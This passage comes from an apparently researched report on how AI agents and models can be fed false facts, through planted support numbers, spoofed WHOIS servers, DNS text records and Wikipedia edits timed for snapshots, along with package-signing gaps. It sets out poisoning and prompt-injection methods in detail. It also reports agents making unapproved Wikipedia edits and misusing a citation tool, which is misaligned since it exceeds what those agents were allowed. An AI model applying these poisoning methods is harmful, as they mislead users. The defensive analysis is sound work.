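The Washington Post's reporter and the search analyst Mike Blumenthal then found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. Two companies' systems are very unlikely to generate the same ten digits by chance. The number also appeared on a web forum, and OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had cited for it seemed to have since been removed. It added that ChatGPT's answers can take time to change after a source disappears, so the survival time T can be longer than the time the page stays online.

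Scammers plant fake phone numbers by repeating them in many places until a search system treats them as established. In December 2025 the security firm Aurascape described a campaign that put fake airline numbers on hacked government and university websites, on popular blogging sites, in YouTube videos and in Yelp reviews. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* reports that when the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search service, for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them a scam call centre's number. Pages that carry fake numbers can cost almost nothing to publish. CYJAX found more than 154 posing as support pages for 14 airlines, all on a free hosting service and in plain text that search engines can easily read.

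A wrong phone number in an AI answer doesn't prove that somebody planted it. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a test by the marketing firm Seer Interactive, measured errors of every kind. Willison (2024) described a man who found a suspicious "Facebook support" number and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was real. The chatbot said it was, which Willison attributes to the model making things up rather than to a page it had read.

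In Rivlin's case, a false-fact attack worked on an AI system in public use. The AI only repeated the planted number, and a person made the call and paid. There seems to be no documented case of an agent that both looked up a planted number and sent money by itself.

Blumenthal and another search specialist, Lily Ray, argue that Google should take business phone numbers only from its databases of vetted information. That would exclude the forum posts and fake support pages. It would also make a fake or hijacked Business Profile more valuable, because fewer other sources could contradict it.

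### WHOIS and RDAP

Domain records show when someone registered a domain, through which company (the registrar), and whom to contact about it. WHOIS, the older way to look them up, returns plain text. The Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), designed in 2015, returns structured data over an encrypted connection. Registries for generic endings such as .com no longer have to offer WHOIS if they run RDAP, according to SIDN's *Rogue Whois servers are a big security risk*.

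WHOIS and RDAP, the two protocols for looking up domain registration records, don't always agree. *WHOIS Right?* (Fernandez, Hureau and colleagues, 2024) compared 164 million records for 55 million domains, including records from different servers for the same domain.

| Field | Who decides the value | Domains with conflicting records |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar's ID number | The body that assigns such numbers | 0.2% |
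| Name servers | The registrant | 1% |
| Expiry date | The registry, from the period paid for | 4.4% |
| Creation date | The registry | 5.7% |
| Contact emails | The registrar or the registrant | 34.5% |
| Registrant's name and organisation | The registrant | Not compared |

Many of the email conflicts probably come from privacy rules, since one record may hide an address while another shows a forwarding address. Name servers, the machines that direct traffic for a domain, are easier to check because the records can be compared with the servers actually in use. Where two records had no name servers in common, RDAP was right in 78.5% of cases and WHOIS in 21%. WHOIS also has no fixed format, so an agent can misread a record that nobody has tampered with. For example, a creation date of "01-02-03" could mean three different days.

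A domain's creation date is a bound field and, like a company's incorporation date, a useful clue. But a fraudster who buys an old domain from its owner also gets the old date. The registrant's name is free text, and many records now hide it.

Agents already treat the details registrants enter as evidence. In a product demonstration by DomainTools, which sells domain data, an AI assistant used a registrant's email address to link one suspicious domain to 47 others and reported them as a single campaign. This inference is reasonable when criminals reuse an address. It is conjecture, but a criminal might also mislead the assistant by registering domains with an innocent person's address, at least where the registrar doesn't verify it.

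### The $20 WHOIS server

Each domain ending has its own WHOIS server, and many programs have the server's address written into their code. The server for .mobi moved some years ago, and its operator let the old server's domain expire in December 2023. watchTowr Labs' *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* describes how researchers bought that domain for $20 and put their own WHOIS server there on 30 August 2024. Its replies listed their company as the owner of every domain queried.

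By 4 September they had received 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems, or about half a million a day. The sources included government and military mail servers and security services such as VirusTotal, which displayed the false owners to its users.

Some of the queries came from companies that issue website certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the real site. An issuer first has to check that the applicant controls the domain. One method was to look up the domain's contact email address in WHOIS and send a confirmation link to it. Whoever ran the WHOIS server could therefore choose who received the link.

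The researchers tested this by requesting a certificate for microsoft.mobi from GlobalSign, a large issuer. At first GlobalSign's system couldn't read their record. After they copied the layout of the genuine record and inserted their own email address, GlobalSign offered to send the link to that address. They stopped there and obtained no certificate. SIDN, which runs the .nl domain, later wrote that false certificates had been issued, but watchTowr Labs' own account contradicts this. Another issuer, Entrust, was using the correct server.

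The researchers had taken over an address where software expected to find the .mobi registry, much as an attacker can claim an abandoned domain named in a vendor's documentation. The registry's entries were unchanged. WHOIS answers carry no signature, so the software could not detect the takeover. RDAP clients normally find the right server through a central list, which makes an outdated address less likely. Encryption alone would not have helped, because the new owner of an expired domain can get a valid certificate for it.

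This attack misled ordinary software. An agent with an outdated WHOIS tool would have received the same false answers, but no one has reported such a case. The researchers have since arranged for the old address to return genuine records.

### Text records and abandoned subdomains

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates domain names into the numerical addresses of computers. It also has text records, in which a domain's owner can publish almost anything. DomainTools' *Malware in DNS* (2025) describes how somebody cut a prank program into hundreds of pieces and stored each in the text record of a different subdomain. The pieces do nothing until other software collects, assembles and runs them.

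Digital Watch's *Hackers hide malware using DNS TXT records* reported that researchers had also found prompt-injection strings in these records. DomainSure, a domain services company, objected that the press coverage never showed that any chatbot had been compromised this way. It added that DNS only carries the data, and that an attacker first needs access to the victim's system.

DomainSure is right that these strings exist and that there is no known victim. The point about a foothold applies more to malware than to hidden instructions. Text records also hold email settings, so an agent asked why a customer's messages keep bouncing might read them as part of its job. The attacker would then need no prior access, only a domain that the agent has a reason to look up. Even then, current models usually ignore such commands.

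*Dangling DNS* (Bachu, 2026) describes another possible attack. If a company deletes a cloud service but forgets the DNS record that points to it, an attacker can claim the abandoned address and control a genuine company subdomain. An agent that trusts the company's name might then follow instructions on the attacker's page. Such takeovers are an old and well-understood problem, but Bachu gives no real case involving an agent, and the article promotes a product that finds forgotten DNS records.

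## Encyclopedias and open knowledge bases

Wikipedia and Wikidata, like OpenStreetMap, usually publish edits immediately and rely on volunteers to correct errors afterwards. AI systems take in content from these sites by several routes, and the route determines how long a false edit has to last to affect them.

### How an edit reaches a model

An agent can look up an article or a Wikidata statement on demand. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* describes a service that returns the latest revision of any article, with up to 50,000 free requests a month. Developers who keep their own copy can subscribe to a stream of every change or download everything at once. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* offers monthly snapshots of all its projects, separate Wikidata files, and versions for offline reading. Search engines store copies of the pages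 they crawl, and an AI assistant may read the stored copy instead of the live article.

| Route | How long a false edit must last | Effect of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Live lookup | Until one agent asks | The next lookup is clean |
| Stream of changes | A few seconds | The copy is clean once it processes the revert |
| Search index | Until the crawler visits | None until the next visit |
| Snapshot used for lookups | Until the export reads the page | None until the user downloads a newer snapshot |
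| Snapshot used for training | Until the export reads the page | None for models already trained |

If someone makes a false edit at a random time and a volunteer reverts it after an hour, a monthly snapshot has about a 1 in 720 chance of including it. If nobody notices the edit for a year, every snapshot taken that year will include it.

Wikimedia Enterprise considers snapshots fine for training but recommends current data for answering users' questions. Its free dataset holds about 10.5 million English and French articles as they stood in May 2026. As with company data, outdated copies appear on other websites. One private site hosts a March 2026 version of Wikipedia's own article *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. According to that article, some Wikimedia supporters worry that many language models don't credit Wikipedia. Without a credit, users can't easily check whether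 volunteers have since removed a claim.

### From edit to correction

When someone saves an edit on Wikipedia, software checks it against filters that volunteers maintain. A filter can warn the editor, tag the edit or block it, for instance when a new account deletes most of a long article. If the edit passes, it normally goes live immediately. Bots revert the most obvious vandalism within seconds or minutes, and volunteer patrollers look through the list of recent changes. Editors can also keep a personal watchlist, which shows them new edits to the articles they have chosen.

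Wikimedia's scoring models help patrollers decide which edits to check first by estimating how likely an edit is to need reverting and how risky its references are. Wikimedia Enterprise includes these scores in the data for each article, so an AI developer could skip a revision with a high risk score and use an earlier one. The scores probably work best on edits that resemble past vandalism, so they may be less reliable for a false sentence that is fluent and has a citation.

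*Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014) describes page protection, which restricts editing on some pages to certain classes of user. Editing articles about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, for example, can require an established account. Another system, pending review, hides a newcomer's edit from most readers until an experienced editor approves it. English Wikipedia uses this system on relatively few pages, and an agent that requests the latest revision through an API may still receive the unapproved text.

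### How long false edits last

The most detailed revert times come from Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They examined all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022, identified reverts by the phrases editors use in their comments, and measured the time between each revert and the previous edit.

| Time since the edit | Share of eventually reverted edits still in place |
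|---|---|
| 5 minutes | About 50% |
| 30 minutes | About 35% |
| 1 hour | About 32% |
| 1 day | About 10% |

Half of these edits were gone within about five minutes, but the rest disappeared much more slowly. An edit that lasted half an hour had about a nine in ten chance of lasting an hour, and nearly a third of those that lasted an hour were still there a day later. This is probably because patrollers concentrate on fresh changes, so an edit they miss stays until a reader notices it.

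The real reversion times are probably longer. Carlini and colleagues assumed that every revert undid the edit immediately before it, which underestimates the time when the vandalism was older. They could also count only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so their figures leave out undiscovered hoaxes.

Newer data on beginners also shows that some reverts come much later than most. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) examined article edits that newcomers made within a 14-day window. Wikipedia had tagged 16,381 of these edits as reverted, and at least 12,666 of the reverts (77%) came within 48 hours. In 1,375 of those cases the newcomers had reverted themselves, mostly to fix small mistakes or undo tests, so a revert does not always mean that a patroller caught something.

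Fudzilla summarises an August 2025 investigation by The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, into a campaign to promote the American composer David Woodard. From 2015, accounts added mentions of Woodard to unrelated articles such as "Pliers". From 2017, they created an article about Woodard in a new language every six days on average. The campaign used up to 200 accounts, and Woodard eventually had articles in 335 languages, more than "dog" or "Jesus". Woodard is a real person, so this was promotion rather than a hoax. It took ten years for anyone to expose the whole campaign.

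### Small editions and Wikidata

Many of Wikipedia's 335 language editions have few active editors, so a small group can dominate one. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) cites research on how a small group took control of the governance of Serbo-Croatian editions. People who investigate abuse can also have conflicts of interest. According to Ground News' *Wikipedia Scandal Erupts, Checkuser Caught in Paid Editing Storm*, a senior administrator of the Serbian edition with access to the confidential data Wikipedia uses to trace fake accounts admitted to paid editing. The administrator maintains that the work complied with the rules.

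Smaller languages also have less other text for a model to learn from, so Wikipedia makes up a larger share of the training data. Carlini and colleagues note that the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

False statements can be harder to notice in Wikidata than in an encyclopedia article, because a Wikidata statement is often a single value, such as a date or a number, with no surrounding prose that might sound wrong. Few people read Wikidata pages directly, although the values can appear in Wikipedia articles in many languages, but software reads them heavily. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation investigated traffic it attributes to OpenAI's agents and found that they had mostly consulted Wikidata and the media archive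 Wikimedia Commons. Nobody seems to have published recent figures on how long false statements survive in Wikidata, which is a serious gap because models readily accept structured query results.

### Timing an edit for a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues collected Wikipedia revert times to study an attack they call frontrunning. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site for training data, so developers download its snapshots. An attacker who knows when the snapshot software will read an article can insert false information shortly before. A volunteer may revert the change minutes later, but the snapshot keeps the false version permanently.

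At the time, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several processes ran in parallel, each working through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers. The whole job took nearly a day, but its start time was public and its speed hardly varied. The time at which it would reach article *i* was therefore roughly

**tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)**

where t₀ is the start of the current snapshot and "prev" marks the same times for the previous one. If the last snapshot reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes after it began, the next would probably do so too.

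Wikipedia doesn't publish when a snapshot reads each article, so the researchers worked it out from the edit histories. Each article must have been read between the last edit included in the snapshot and the first edit left out, an interval often several days long. Because the software read the articles in order, the researchers could use edits to neighbouring articles to narrow that interval. Their estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and most predictions for the next snapshot were accurate to within about half an hour.

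An attacker then has to choose between editing too early, which gives volunteers time to revert, and editing too late for the snapshot. With D as the set of articles and *a* as a shift that moves all the edits earlier or later, the researchers calculated the share of edits that would succeed as

**A(a) = (1/|D|) × Σ (1 − Rᵢ(a)) × (1 − Lᵢ(a))**, summed over all articles i in D

Here Rᵢ is the chance that somebody reverts the edit before the snapshot reaches the article, and Lᵢ is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. The best value of *a* gave a success rate of 6.5%.

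That figure assumes one attempt per article and takes the least favourable time within each interval, so a persistent attacker could do better on a few chosen articles. In practice, nobody could have poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that poisoning far less of it would be enough to affect a model.

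The same calculation for 35 other languages gave rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of them, the attack would have been easier than in English. The main reason was that smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable, not that moderation was slower.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. The snapshot software could read articles in random order, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of articles if the process took 24 hours. The estimate assumes that volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, which looks low because one revert in ten takes more than a day. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reverts that trusted editors made in the meantime. This would let through about 10% of bad edits, compared with about 50% for a five-minute wait.

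### What has changed since 2023

The Wikimedia Foundation has since changed the process, but apparently for other reasons. On 12 January 2026 it decided to make snapshots only once a month and to publish a new type of export alongside the old one, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. Another page there, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, gives the aim as a more dependable service. Neither page mentions a random order or a delay for review.

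Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities, but each remains the latest version for longer. The new exports come from an internal database, part of which updates automatically each day, so the formula above may no longer apply. If the new system records all articles at the same moment, attacks could become easier to time. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement. The old system still produces a widely used file of current articles without their edit histories, and a developer on the project wrote that there were no plans to remove it.

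AI companies that buy data from Wikimedia Enterprise can take snapshots on their own schedule, which outsiders would find hard to predict. None of these changes protects against an edit that nobody notices, because the attacker doesn't need to time it.

### Paid and state-linked editing

Wikipedia requires paid editors to disclose that they are paid. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* that the PR firm Portland Communications had hired middlemen to edit articles for clients without this disclosure. The report draws on interviews with six former employees. The firm had been caught editing Wikipedia before, and one of the six recalled that "the question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught."

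For Qatar, soon to host the 2022 football World Cup, the edits added qualifications to critical reports or buried them under more favourable material. Portland and Qatar did not respond to the Bureau. Other edits concerned AGRA, a billion-dollar agricultural project, and one side in Libya's divided government. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* reports that the Bureau traced a network of 26 accounts controlled by one person. Wikipedia's volunteers eventually banned the network on suspicion of paid editing, and the AGRA edits were undone after the violations came to light.

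In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), researcher Alberto Fittarelli explains that editors easily spot blatant changes, whereas small ones seem credible because people hardly notice them. Small edits are also a problem for any defence that looks for false statements. For example, if somebody moves criticism to the end of an article, an agent that summarises the article will probably give that criticism less weight, even though every sentence is true.

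Outsiders with time to investigate can speed up a correction. After the UK sacked Peter Mandelson as its ambassador to the US in September 2025, somebody edited his Wikipedia article to play down his links with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Bureau alerted Wikipedia's volunteers, who in January 2026 banned two accounts for undisclosed paid editing, and the missing content was restored. Beutler Ink, a consultancy that advises clients on Wikipedia, describes the case in its post *Is time running out for Wikipedia?*

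State influence is harder to establish, because critics often disagree about what a fair article would look like. The Cipher Brief (2026) argues that Wikipedia presents the broadcaster Al Jazeera too favourably and that this is deliberate. It calls Al Jazeera a Qatari influence operation, a judgement that many readers would dispute. It also argues, less controversially, that the disclosure rule works only if volunteers detect violations.

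A state can also influence articles through their sources. *Exposing Pravda* (Châtelet, 2025) investigates how the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, uses Wikipedia and AI chatbots to spread its material. A citation in a Wikipedia article can make such a site look more reputable to a reader or a model. But a link doesn't show who added it, or that any chatbot relied on it.

### Edits meant to influence AI models

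Some Wikipedia editors now want to reach AI models as well as readers. Brazilek and colleagues studied 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that includes one of the three authors. The group adds sourced facts about animal welfare to articles on fast-food chains, politicians and similar subjects. The researchers describe the edits as accurate and within Wikipedia's rules, so this was advocacy rather than an attempt to plant false facts. However, an attacker's edits could enter training data in the same way.

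The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 118 passages from these edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They estimated how much each passage had affected the model's predictions. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the group's edits in each of five runs. For other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten did, about as many as expected by chance. Passages with specific commitments and dates had the most influence.

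In another test, a model trained only on the group's passages had a perplexity of 8.4 on animal welfare text, compared with 11.9 for the original model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The paper calls this text "held-out", meaning the model had not trained on it, but the description of the method suggests the test used the training passages.

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a small editing campaign "measurably shapes" how language models handle the campaign's topics, which goes further than their evidence. Half of their training passages came from the campaign, but 125 edits would be a tiny fraction of a commercial model's training data. Any text on animal welfare might have had the same effect, because the random passages were mostly about other subjects. The researchers also note that they measured predictions, not what a chatbot tells its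 users.

### A championship that never took place

One experiment traced a false Wikipedia edit into chatbots' answers. In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, the security researcher Ron Stoner describes inventing a world championship for the card game 6 Nimmt! and declaring himself the winner. In about 20 minutes, he registered a domain for about $12, published a press release there written by a language model, and added a paragraph to Wikipedia's article on the game, citing only the press release. When Stoner later asked several chatbots who the world champion was, they repeated the claim.

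Stoner chose this subject because no real champion existed to contradict the claim and very few other pages could compete with it in a search. The Wikipedia paragraph and the press release seemed to confirm each other, although Stoner had written both. The paragraph stayed up for about a year, until somebody removed it within minutes of Stoner's confession.

The experiment can't show how much the Wikipedia edit contributed, since the chatbots could also have found Stoner's website. Two similar cases suggest that the edit may not have been necessary. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a reporter who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating tech journalists on a personal website. Google's Gemini and other chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. That is far too fast for training, despite the post's title, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching. Simon Willison,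 in replies to SEJeff's Hacker News post *I won a championship that doesn't exist*, recalled naming a whale "Teresa T" in 2024 with only a blog post and a video caption. For a few weeks, AI search tools gave that as the whale's name.

To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare questions where only the website makes the claim with questions where Wikipedia repeats it. No one seems to have done this, and Stoner's article doesn't report how many times each chatbot was asked.

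Stoner also suggests catching such edits with software that flags a new paragraph on a little-read page if its only source is a website registered at about the same time. An attacker could evade this by buying an old domain or waiting a few months, but either would make the edit harder to insert.

### Is it ethical to plant a false edit?

Carlini and colleagues recognised that inserting malicious edits into Wikipedia and timing the reverts would give the most accurate results, but they considered this unethical and worked only from public edit histories. This made their results less certain, since they had to infer reverts from comments and couldn't observe a false edit passing into a snapshot. They told Wikimedia about the vulnerability before publishing.

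Stoner's test produced direct evidence, and a fake card game title is about as harmless as a false claim can be. But the test misled readers of a real encyclopedia for a year without their consent, and volunteers had to remove the false claim. The title may also have entered training data. A shorter test would have avoided much of this, though it wouldn't have shown how long the paragraph could last.

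The hot-dog ranking seems easier to defend because the reporter published it on a personal site, used invented people and colleagues who had agreed to take part, and left no work for volunteers. It still misinformed some chatbot users. Researchers testing only whether an agent believes an altered article can avoid misinforming anyone by changing a private copy, as Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did with their code database.

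A private copy can't show how quickly real search indexes pick up an edit or drop it. Researchers could study that without planting anything, by asking AI assistants about facts that vandals have just changed and asking again after volunteers revert the changes. No published study seems to have done this.

### Machine-written text and unapproved agents

Wikipedia's editors have spent much of the past two years dealing with text from language models. Data Phoenix describes large numbers of AI-written drafts, from gibberish to plausible prose full of invented facts. On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions for translation and for copyediting one's own writing, according to Particle News.

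The ban gives editors a reason to remove doubtful text without checking every claim in it, which saves them a lot of work. It does less against deliberate poisoning, because a person can type a false sentence by hand, and the machine-written part of Stoner's hoax was on a different website.

*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a report by the non-profit Wiki Education on its work in 2025, describes checking course participants' edits with an AI detector almost in real time. Wiki Education automatically emailed participants whose text looked machine-written, and used a training module to teach them never to paste chatbot output into Wikipedia. This works because the organisation knows who its participants are and can teach them, but it wouldn't reach an attacker who creates a new account outside the course.

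AI agents have also begun to edit on their own. Volunteers blocked an account called TomWikiAssist as an unapproved bot, and the agent behind it then published complaints about the decision. Gizmodo reports that its operator "might have suggested" that it write about the episode, so the complaints were probably not the agent's own idea.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed a larger case, involving unapproved edits by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Almost all of the edits were tests, and none appeared on pages that general readers see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). A few were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, adds that the agents made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May, and that OpenAI did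 not respond to questions. The foundation found no evidence that the agents stole information.

Although these edits did not poison any articles, the foundation warned that agents could make misleading edits "at scale", leaving volunteers to find and undo them. Stoner needed 20 minutes for one false claim. An agent could prepare many such claims, each with its own website, while the number of people checking them stayed the same.

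### Open correction and overstretched volunteers

After an account on X used the Portland story to attack Wikipedia, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism defended the encyclopedia in *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*. The Portland case offers some support for the title's claim, since the firm had to work through middlemen and volunteers banned the network. The public edit history also let journalists reconstruct what had happened, which would be impossible with most websites. Anyone who spots a false claim can remove it immediately, without waiting for a registrar or a company's support desk.

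The opposing argument is that a bad edit can be reverted only after somebody spots it. Fast median revert times mainly reflect crude vandalism and busy pages. *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* reports that a sample of heavily edited articles rarely went more than a day without a revert. Stoner's paragraph was on a page that few people watched, and its citation looked respectable to anyone who didn't follow it.

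Little-read pages can therefore be better targets, even though fewer agents consult them. As an invented example, suppose agents look up a popular article 10,000 times a day and volunteers remove a false sentence after five minutes. About 35 lookups will return the sentence. If agents look up an obscure article only twice a day but the false sentence lasts 400 days, 800 lookups will return it. Wikipedia may thus be very good at removing vandalism and still be a risky source for an agent with an obscure question. The agent may also need Wikipedia most for such questions, because the model remembers little about the subject and few other pages cover it.

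## What signatures and verified identities can prove

Volunteers can correct a false Wikipedia article because anyone can read it. Few people look inside a published software package, so package registries have put more effort into proving where a file came from. Company credentials similarly serve to prove which company a person is acting for.

A digital signature is a code computed from a file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Developers once had to keep their private keys secret for years, and users had to find out whose key was whose. PyPI eventually dropped signatures made with these long-lived keys, and in November 2024 it began accepting attestations, which are signed statements about where a file came from (PyPI, 2024).

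The newer approach has three parts. Sigstore is a public service that lets a build server sign files with a key it uses once and throws away. Trusted publishing lets a project specify which build workflow may upload its releases, so the project doesn't need a long-lived password or token. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for how much a build service must record and how well it must protect that record.

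### From build to installation

Suppose a project keeps its code on GitHub and has GitHub's servers build each release for PyPI. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes the signing, which fits into a release like this:

1. GitHub issues the build a token, a short-lived signed message that names the repository and the workflow.
2. The build creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, which returns a certificate linking the key to that repository and workflow.
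3. The build writes an attestation with the file's name and checksum, signs it with the private key and discards the key.
4. Sigstore records the signing in a public log, which outsiders can audit.
5. The build uses a second token to log in to PyPI. PyPI compares the token with the workflow the project has registered, checks the attestation and publishes it with the file.
6. Before installation, a program can recompute the checksum, verify the signature, certificate and log entry, and compare the signer with the one the user expects.

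| Part | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | An authorised workflow made the upload | Who controlled the workflow |
| Certificate and signature | The file hasn't changed since that workflow signed it | Whether the file was harmless when signed |
| Public log | The signing is on record | Whether anyone reads the record |
| SLSA provenance | Which source and build process produced the file | Whether the source is safe |

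PyPI's basic attestation covers only the first two rows and the log. It shows that an authorised publisher released the file, but not how the file was built. PyPI says an attestation shows where a package came from, "but not whether you should trust it".

### How many releases are signed, and who checks

More than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and over 20% of that year's uploads came through it, according to PyPI (2025). Attestations are still rare across whole registries. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found them for between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages on PyPI, npm and the main registries for Rust and Ruby.

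Signed provenance is much more common among active packages. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found it on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. The study excluded packages with fewer than four releases since April 2024, which left only about one in seven of the randomly drawn packages. If none of the excluded packages had provenance, the rate across all packages would be about 3.5%, which is consistent with the first study.

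Nobody seems to have counted how many installers or agents verify attestations. Probably few do, because the ordinary install commands for Python and JavaScript don't appear to verify them by default. ONNX, a machine-learning project, tells its users to install a separate program and run it on each file. A third-party script, *Verifies pypi-attestations in a build pipeline*, checks packages before pip installs them, but its author warns that pip may then select a slightly different set of packages from the one checked.

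Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative to npm's own package manager, has offered a simpler check that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. The check is off by default, and Santos-Grueiro found it enabled in 4,516 public GitHub repositories. It tests only whether evidence exists, so it doesn't confirm that the evidence names the right project. An agent that runs a standard install command relies on its package manager's checks, so in most cases it probably installs the file without verifying any attestation.

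### A forged upload by an outsider

If an attacker steals a maintainer's publishing token and uploads malware from a laptop, the release will lack the project's usual attestation because the attacker can't get a certificate for the project's workflow. This protects users only if the registry rejects the release or the installer detects that the attestation is missing.

In the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, two malicious versions came through the project's own workflow and had attestations. Someone later used an old token to upload two more without attestations. A check for missing attestations would have flagged only the later pair. Martin-Jones notes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the attestation records still helped responders trace what the attacker had done.

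Having the registry refuse uploads is the stronger defence. npm and the Rust registry let a project block uploads made with a token. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks with 41 malicious releases and found that this setting would have blocked the 20 that attackers published with only a stolen token. It would not have blocked the other 21, which came from a hijacked account, because whoever controls the account can change the setting.

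The pnpm check flagged 17 of the 41. It can only work where earlier releases had some evidence, which was true of 17.5% of the packages in a larger count of 1,654 attacked npm packages. Attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the check with the access they already had, in most cases by building the malware in their own repository, which would have given it genuine provenance from the wrong repository.

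An installer could close that gap by comparing the repository and workflow with those of earlier releases. This would have raised at least one alert for 13.9% of the packages with two or more signed releases. Comparing the branch or tag as well raises the figure to 75.8%, because many projects sign each release from a new tag. A Python lock file (a list of the exact packages a project uses) can record who published each package. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that this would have alerted users when an attacker uploaded malicious releases directly to PyPI.

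The pnpm check can raise false alarms. With it switched on, 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages failed to install. Fourteen of the failures came from one release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older version. pnpm reported it as a possible takeover.

### A compromised build system

In the TanStack attack of May 2026, the malware had valid attestations. They named the right repository, workflow and branch because the attacker's code ran inside the real build. An installer that ran every check in step 6 would have accepted all 84 malicious versions.

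When npm introduced trusted publishing, GitHub (2025), which owns npm, said the credentials it used "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". The TanStack attacker stole one, and its short lifetime gave little protection because the attack took only six minutes.

npm's provenance reaches SLSA's Build Level 2, according to SLSA's post on the attack (SLSA, 2026), although several reports said that the malware met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds apart, so that one build can't plant files in another's cache or reach the signing credentials. A Level 3 service would have blocked the route this attacker took.

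Isolation doesn't help if the attacker changes the source code. In the Red Hat attack three weeks later, the intruder added malicious code and started the existing build process, according to getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat*. Even a perfectly isolated service would have built and signed that code. SLSA now has a separate set of levels for source code, with records of who reviewed a change. Attackers have repeatedly published through projects' own trusted publishers. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages released this way.

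Other evidence could have exposed the TanStack malware. Both builds that published it failed because a test caught a problem, so an alert for releases from failed builds would have gone off within minutes. An independent rebuild from the same source would have produced a file that differed from the published one.

Rebuilding is hard to use as a routine check, though, because legitimate packages often fail it too. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages automatically. Among npm packages with provenance, they completed 72.4% of the rebuilds, and 73.2% of those matched the published file closely enough to count as verified. That is about 53% overall, so requiring a verified rebuild would reject nearly half of these packages. Many mismatches had harmless causes, such as a slightly newer version of a build tool.

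npm's staged publishing puts a person back into the process. The build uploads a release, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Since September 2026, the maintainer can't approve it until npm's malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). A TanStack maintainer would probably have refused 84 releases that nobody had planned. A single malicious release that coincided with a real one might have been harder to spot.

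### An honest signature under an invented name

The third attacker registers a package name that AI models tend to invent. They open a GitHub account, write a malicious program, set up trusted publishing and release the package. Its attestation is accurate, because the attacker's workflow did build the file from the attacker's source. The package has no earlier releases to compare this one with, and a user who has never heard of it has no reason to expect a particular publisher.

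| Case | Valid signature from the usual publisher? | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload with a stolen token | No | A ban on token uploads, or a comparison with earlier releases |
| Compromised build | Yes | Isolated builds, a human approval step or an independent rebuild |
| Invented name | Yes, but the publisher is the attacker | Nothing in the signing scheme |

Looking up the name in the registry doesn't help with the third case either, because the name now exists. Hillah and colleagues built a detector that also uses bound fields and other metadata, such as the package's age and number of releases. In their tests it flagged two registered packages, giving each about a 30% probability of being a suspicious import. That justifies reviewing the packages but not blocking them, and both may be legitimate.

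Provenance works better against an outsider who copies the name of a company's private package, because the company knows which repository its package comes from and can require it. This attack, called dependency confusion, changes which registry delivers the file, and most signing schemes still do not record the registry, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

### Credentials for organisations

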